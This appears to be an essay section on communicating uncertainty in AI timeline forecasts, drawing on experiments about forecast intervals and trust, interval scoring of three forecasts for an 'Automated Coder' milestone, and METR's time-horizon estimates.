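Forecasters who want governments or workers to prepare need them to act on the forecast as well as trust its source. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) studied this in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, which reports 12 experiments with 17,615 people, most of whom were predicting sports results for money. In one experiment, participants saw a statistical model's best prediction that two American football teams would score a total of 45 points. Half also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's.

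People chose the model about 3 percentage points more often when it came with an interval. They chose it more often in nine of the ten sports experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in five. In another experiment, on guessing other people's preferences, 75% and 95% intervals worked equally well.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people use a forecast's interval to check their own guesses. Someone who expects an AI milestone in 2090 may treat a forecast of "2029" as just another opinion. If the forecaster adds that there is a 90% chance the milestone will arrive by 2050, that person learns that the forecaster thinks 2090 is very unlikely.

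Three points is a small gain, and the setting favoured the intervals, which came from past results or professional oddsmakers and covered games that were over within days. AGI intervals come from judgement, so people may trust them less. The experiments are still good evidence that a range doesn't make people ignore a forecast, as the fifth premise requires.

How a forecaster expresses doubt also matters. Across the 11 studies in Gaertig and Simmons (2018), *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 4,806 people rated advisers who said they were "not sure" below confident ones. They did not rate advisers lower for giving a range or a probability, and when they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception: participants disliked it when a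 confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

### What readers make of a wide range

None of this evidence suggests that the width of a range matters much. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range, people thought the figure was just as uncertain, and trust changed only slightly. But each participant saw only one range, whereas the public sees AI forecasts side by side, often in the same chart, and can compare their widths.

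In five experiments reported in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues showed 923 people forecasts from two teams of climate scientists. For example, one team predicted warming of 1.1°C to 6.4°C and the other 2.2°C to 5.4°C. The wider range contains the narrower one, so it must be at least as likely to be right. But only about 40% of participants chose the wide range when asked which forecast was more likely or more certain to be correct. When asked which forecast conveyed more certainty, most chose the narrow one. Participants also tended to rate the team with the narrow range as more expert.

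Løhre and colleagues propose giving two intervals, a narrow one for people who want information and a wide one for people who want to be safe. The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes an interval for AGI that could serve as the narrow one, though it is still 26 years wide. It runs from 2039 to 2065 and covers the middle half of the median expert's probability if AGI arrives this century. Forecasters could also state an interval's probability. Løhre and colleagues cite a study in which most people judged a wide interval with a 90% probability more certain than a narrow one with a 50% probability.

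Readers also disagree about which values in a range are most likely. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found in three studies that some people imagine something like a bell curve, with the middle values most likely, and others don't. People who are better with numbers are more likely to imagine a bell curve, as are people who see a best estimate along with the range.

Most AI timelines are far from the bell curve that a reader could reasonably imagine around an unemployment figure. In August 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave an 80% interval of June 2027 to October 2070 for an Automated Coder. The middle of that range is early 2049, but his median was January 2030. Someone who saw only the range and pictured a bell curve would think Lifland expected the milestone 19 years later than he did.

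A wide range also leaves room for wishful reading that a single date doesn't. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found that people's worldviews affect which values they think are most likely within a range, though the effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A technology investor and a sceptic could both read "2027 to 2070" as support for their views.

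Ranges may also make a vivid story less influential. In the mock intelligence forecasts used in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010), the narrative seemed to influence readers less when the probability was given as a range instead of a single figure. If dates work the same way, printing the forecasters' intervals next to the title of *AI 2027* might have made its readers less certain of the year.

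### Three forecasts of the same event

Experiments on trust can't show which forecast is better. That requires a scoring rule. The AI Futures Project published clear percentiles for the Automated Coder from three forecasters in August 2026, before their latest revisions.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3.25 years |
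| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43.3 years |

Statisticians grade such forecasts with the interval score, in which lower is better. For an 80% interval measured in years, it is:

interval score = width + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside

With a multiplier of 10, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster considers extending an interval by one year at its later end. This adds one penalty point for certain and saves ten if the event happens after the new end, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is more than one in ten. A forecaster who wants a good score will therefore put the later end at their true 90th percentile, where a 10% chance remains that the event happens later. The same reasoning applies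 to the early end.

The table below scores the three intervals for three possible arrival dates. It also scores the single years 2027 and 2030, which contain Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, as if each were an 80% interval one year wide.

| Forecast | Arrives mid-2028 | Arrives January 2032 | Arrives January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's interval | 3.3 | 20.8 | 50.8 |
| Halstead's interval | 23 | 23 | 23 |
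| Lifland's interval | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| "2027" | 6 | 41 | 71 |
| "2030" | 16 | 11 | 41 |

If the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2028, all three intervals contain the date, and Kokotajlo's scores best by a wide margin because it is the narrowest. If it arrives in January 2032, Kokotajlo's interval misses the date by 21 months but still scores better than Halstead's, which contains it. Kokotajlo's interval scores worse than Halstead's if the milestone arrives after about March 2032, and worse than Lifland's if it arrives after about April 2034.

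The bare year "2027" beats Kokotajlo's interval only if the milestone arrives between early 2027 and about March 2028. It scores worse than his interval in all three columns, and if the milestone arrives in January 2035, it is the worst forecast in the table. But "2030" beats Lifland's interval in every column, even though the arrival date always falls within Lifland's interval and never in 2030.

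Lifland's interval is still a better forecast on average than "2030", if his probabilities are right. The columns leave out the late arrivals that his interval allows for. He gives a one-in-ten chance that the milestone comes after October 2070, and in those cases "2030" would score almost 400 points worse than the interval on penalties alone. Averaged over all the outcomes he thinks possible, the extra penalties when the milestone falls outside his interval are enough to cancel everything "2030" gains by being narrow. "2030" is also penalized whenever the milestone arrives inside the interval but in a different year.

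The Automated Coder can arrive only once, so the public will see one outcome rather than an average. That outcome could easily make an overconfident forecaster look better than a careful one.

A forecaster with a good interval score may still lose trust. Yaniv and Foster's measure of error allows for the width of the estimate. For an arrival in January 2032, it gives an error of about 1 for Kokotajlo's interval, about 0.3 for Halstead's, and 4.5 for the bare year "2027". Kokotajlo's interval has a better interval score than Halstead's, but he would lose more trust if people judge errors as Yaniv and Foster suggested. The bare year ranks last of the three on both measures.

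### The case for naming a date

A date has advantages that these calculations leave out. People can remember it, as the Reserve Bank of Australia found when the public remembered "2024" and forgot the conditions. Anyone can check it, whereas nobody could show that Lifland's interval ended too early until 2070. Defenders of headline dates also say that a date prompts people to act.

The claim about action has the weakest support. Menon and Zhang found little evidence that a nearer date makes people more supportive of new policies. In the sports experiments, people followed a single best guess slightly less often than one with an interval. The best evidence for the claim comes from central banks, where single projections guided people's expectations slightly better than projections with an uncertainty band, until people learned of an error.

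A better argument for headline dates is that people remember them, but this counts in their favour only if what people remember is true. "As early as 2027" would be an accurate headline for all three August forecasts, because every author's 10th percentile fell in 2027. But a reader who remembered only that headline would not know that the forecasters' medians ranged from 2027 to 2030 and their 90th percentiles from 2030 to 2070.

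The main practical objection to intervals is that a forecaster who publishes one can't make anyone print it. Newspapers dropped the range from the Arctic forecast for 2016, and fan charts rarely appeared in the news. The BBC experiment weakens one excuse for leaving ranges out, because readers of a real article trusted it no less when the range appeared in the first paragraph. But those readers had already opened the article, so the experiment couldn't show whether a range in a headline would put people off reading.

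The objection that a 43-year range is useless to a planner is partly right. Someone deciding in 2027 whether to start a four-year degree in computer programming can't do much with "2027 to 2070". The range shows how uncertain the forecaster is about when the Automated Coder will arrive, but the student needs to know how likely it is to arrive by graduation in 2031. The underlying forecast puts that chance at a little over 50%, and Kokotajlo's puts it at more than 90%. A student could act sensibly on either number.

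All three forecasters put the chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 at 10% or more, so a government preparing for an early arrival could ignore most of their disagreement. The differences matter more for decisions that depend on AI arriving late, such as how to fund pensions for programmers who will retire in the 2050s.

### METR's intervals as a test

METR has published wide intervals around its time-horizon estimates for long enough to show how well the intervals hold up. The figures here are for tasks that an AI can complete half the time.

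In January METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models after expanding its task set from 170 to 228. It gives old and new estimates for seven of them, and six of the new estimates fall inside the old intervals. The exception is a version of GPT-4 whose estimate fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old lower limit of 4.0. The single estimates changed much more than their precision would suggest. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Readers who knew only the old single estimates would think METR had made large errors, although the intervals had allowed for most of the changes.

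The test was easier than it sounds because most of the tasks were the same both times. An honest interval can be very wide. METR's earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268, so the upper limit was more than four times the estimate. After adding more long tasks, METR raised the estimate to 320 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 170 and 729.

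In March METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated some recent estimates, which lowered them by up to 20%. METR (2026) then checked how other reasonable choices would have changed the results. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting a different curve to the results could lower recent estimates by up to 35%. The intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it, generally covered these alternatives, although METR designed them to allow only for chance in which tasks and attempts went into the test.

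Since 8 May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Few AI forecasters give a similar warning about where their evidence runs out.

No survey has tested whether the intervals protected trust in METR. Specialists have kept using its figures through the re-estimates and the correction, though they have few alternatives. They sometimes leave out the intervals. Todd, for example, scored the Forecasting Research Institute's panel by comparing its forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 with a measured 3.1 hours in May. If that measurement was uncertain by a factor of two each way, the true figure could have been between about 1.5 and 6 hours.

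METR's intervals also don't translate directly into an interval for a date. Suppose an AI milestone requires a time horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is about eight and a half doublings from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. METR's trend since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days, puts the milestone about three years after the end of 2025, while its trend since 2024, with a doubling time of 89 days, puts it about two years after. Starting from the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 instead of the top delays the date by only nine months. The choice of trend matters more, and so does the guess that a year's work is the right threshold. A forecaster who copied METR's interval and ignored both choices would publish an interval that was too narrow.

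### Ways to publish a forecast

A forecaster needs to define the event before choosing between a date and an interval. Under the interval score, each year beyond the end of an interval adds ten points, so if two graders disagreed by one year about when the Automated Coder arrived, their scores for Kokotajlo could differ by three times the width of his interval. They might well disagree, because the definition depends on which of two things a company would rather give up, a choice no company will ever have to make. The Forecasting Research Institute's method is to ask a panel whether the milestone has arrived, which may give a late answer but at least gives a public one that settles the matter.

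When the milestone is defined, the best replacement for a headline date is probably the chance of reaching it by a named year, such as "a 50% chance by January 2030". People can remember the date, and planners get the kind of number they need. This format also expresses uncertainty as a number instead of with words like "probably" or "not sure", and people seem not to hold numerical probabilities against an adviser. Giving probabilities for two or three years works better than giving one, because it shows the shape of the forecast. Lifland's forecast could read "10% by mid-2027, 50% by January 2030, 90% by October 2070". Adamczewski's two-point summary of the researcher survey works the same way.

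Journalists can still shorten "50% by 2030" to "2030". If the event doesn't happen by then, experts may also lose at least as much trust as they would have with a verbal forecast, since numbers protected experts no better than words did in the disaster experiments when a likely event failed to happen.

Labelling a median as a median takes almost no effort and would have prevented much of the confusion over *AI 2027*. A labelled median also makes a range easier to accept. When van der Bles and colleagues told people that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000", with no central figure, trust in the number dropped. When they also gave the central figure of 116,000, trust didn't drop significantly. However, Dieckmann and colleagues found that a central figure encourages people to imagine a bell curve. If a forecast is skewed, the forecaster should add a simple chart or say that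 the milestone could come decades after the median but only a few years before it.

A public log of revisions helps when forecasts change. METR keeps a dated list of changes to its estimates, and its entry for 3 March 2026 reports the statistical mistake in the same plain style it uses for new models. The AI Futures Project now intends to update its forecasts regularly, and its August update included a chart of recent shifts and an appendix tracing its AGI forecasts back to 2021. The snowfall experiments suggest that revising a forecast damages trust less than leaving it unchanged and being wrong. A log also lets journalists compare one median with another. However, anyone who wants to mock the forecaster can still present a long list of changed dates as admissions of error.

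In principle, self-grading does more for trust because it gives listeners a reason to believe the next interval. There is some evidence for this. In one of Gaertig and Simmons's sports experiments, people who first saw the model's past predictions and the results followed its advice about 9 percentage points more often, three times the typical gain from an interval. But the experiment gave them little other information about how many hits to expect in a baseball game, so they may have used the past results to learn about baseball rather than about the model.

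Forecasters who grade their own predictions also choose how to score them. The AI Futures Project picked the less flattering of its averages when it graded *AI 2027*, but a reader can't assume that others will do the same. It would be fairer for forecasters to publish short-range intervals for things outsiders can measure, such as benchmark scores, and let someone else calculate the interval scores. Twenty such forecasts would start to show whether a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome about 80% of the time. If only eight of the twenty did, listeners would have good reason to treat the forecaster's other predictions, including the date for AGI, as less certain than stated. If sixteen did, listeners would still know little about the accuracy of the AGI interval, because a forecaster can be good at predicting next spring's benchmark scores and have no special knowledge of the 2040s.
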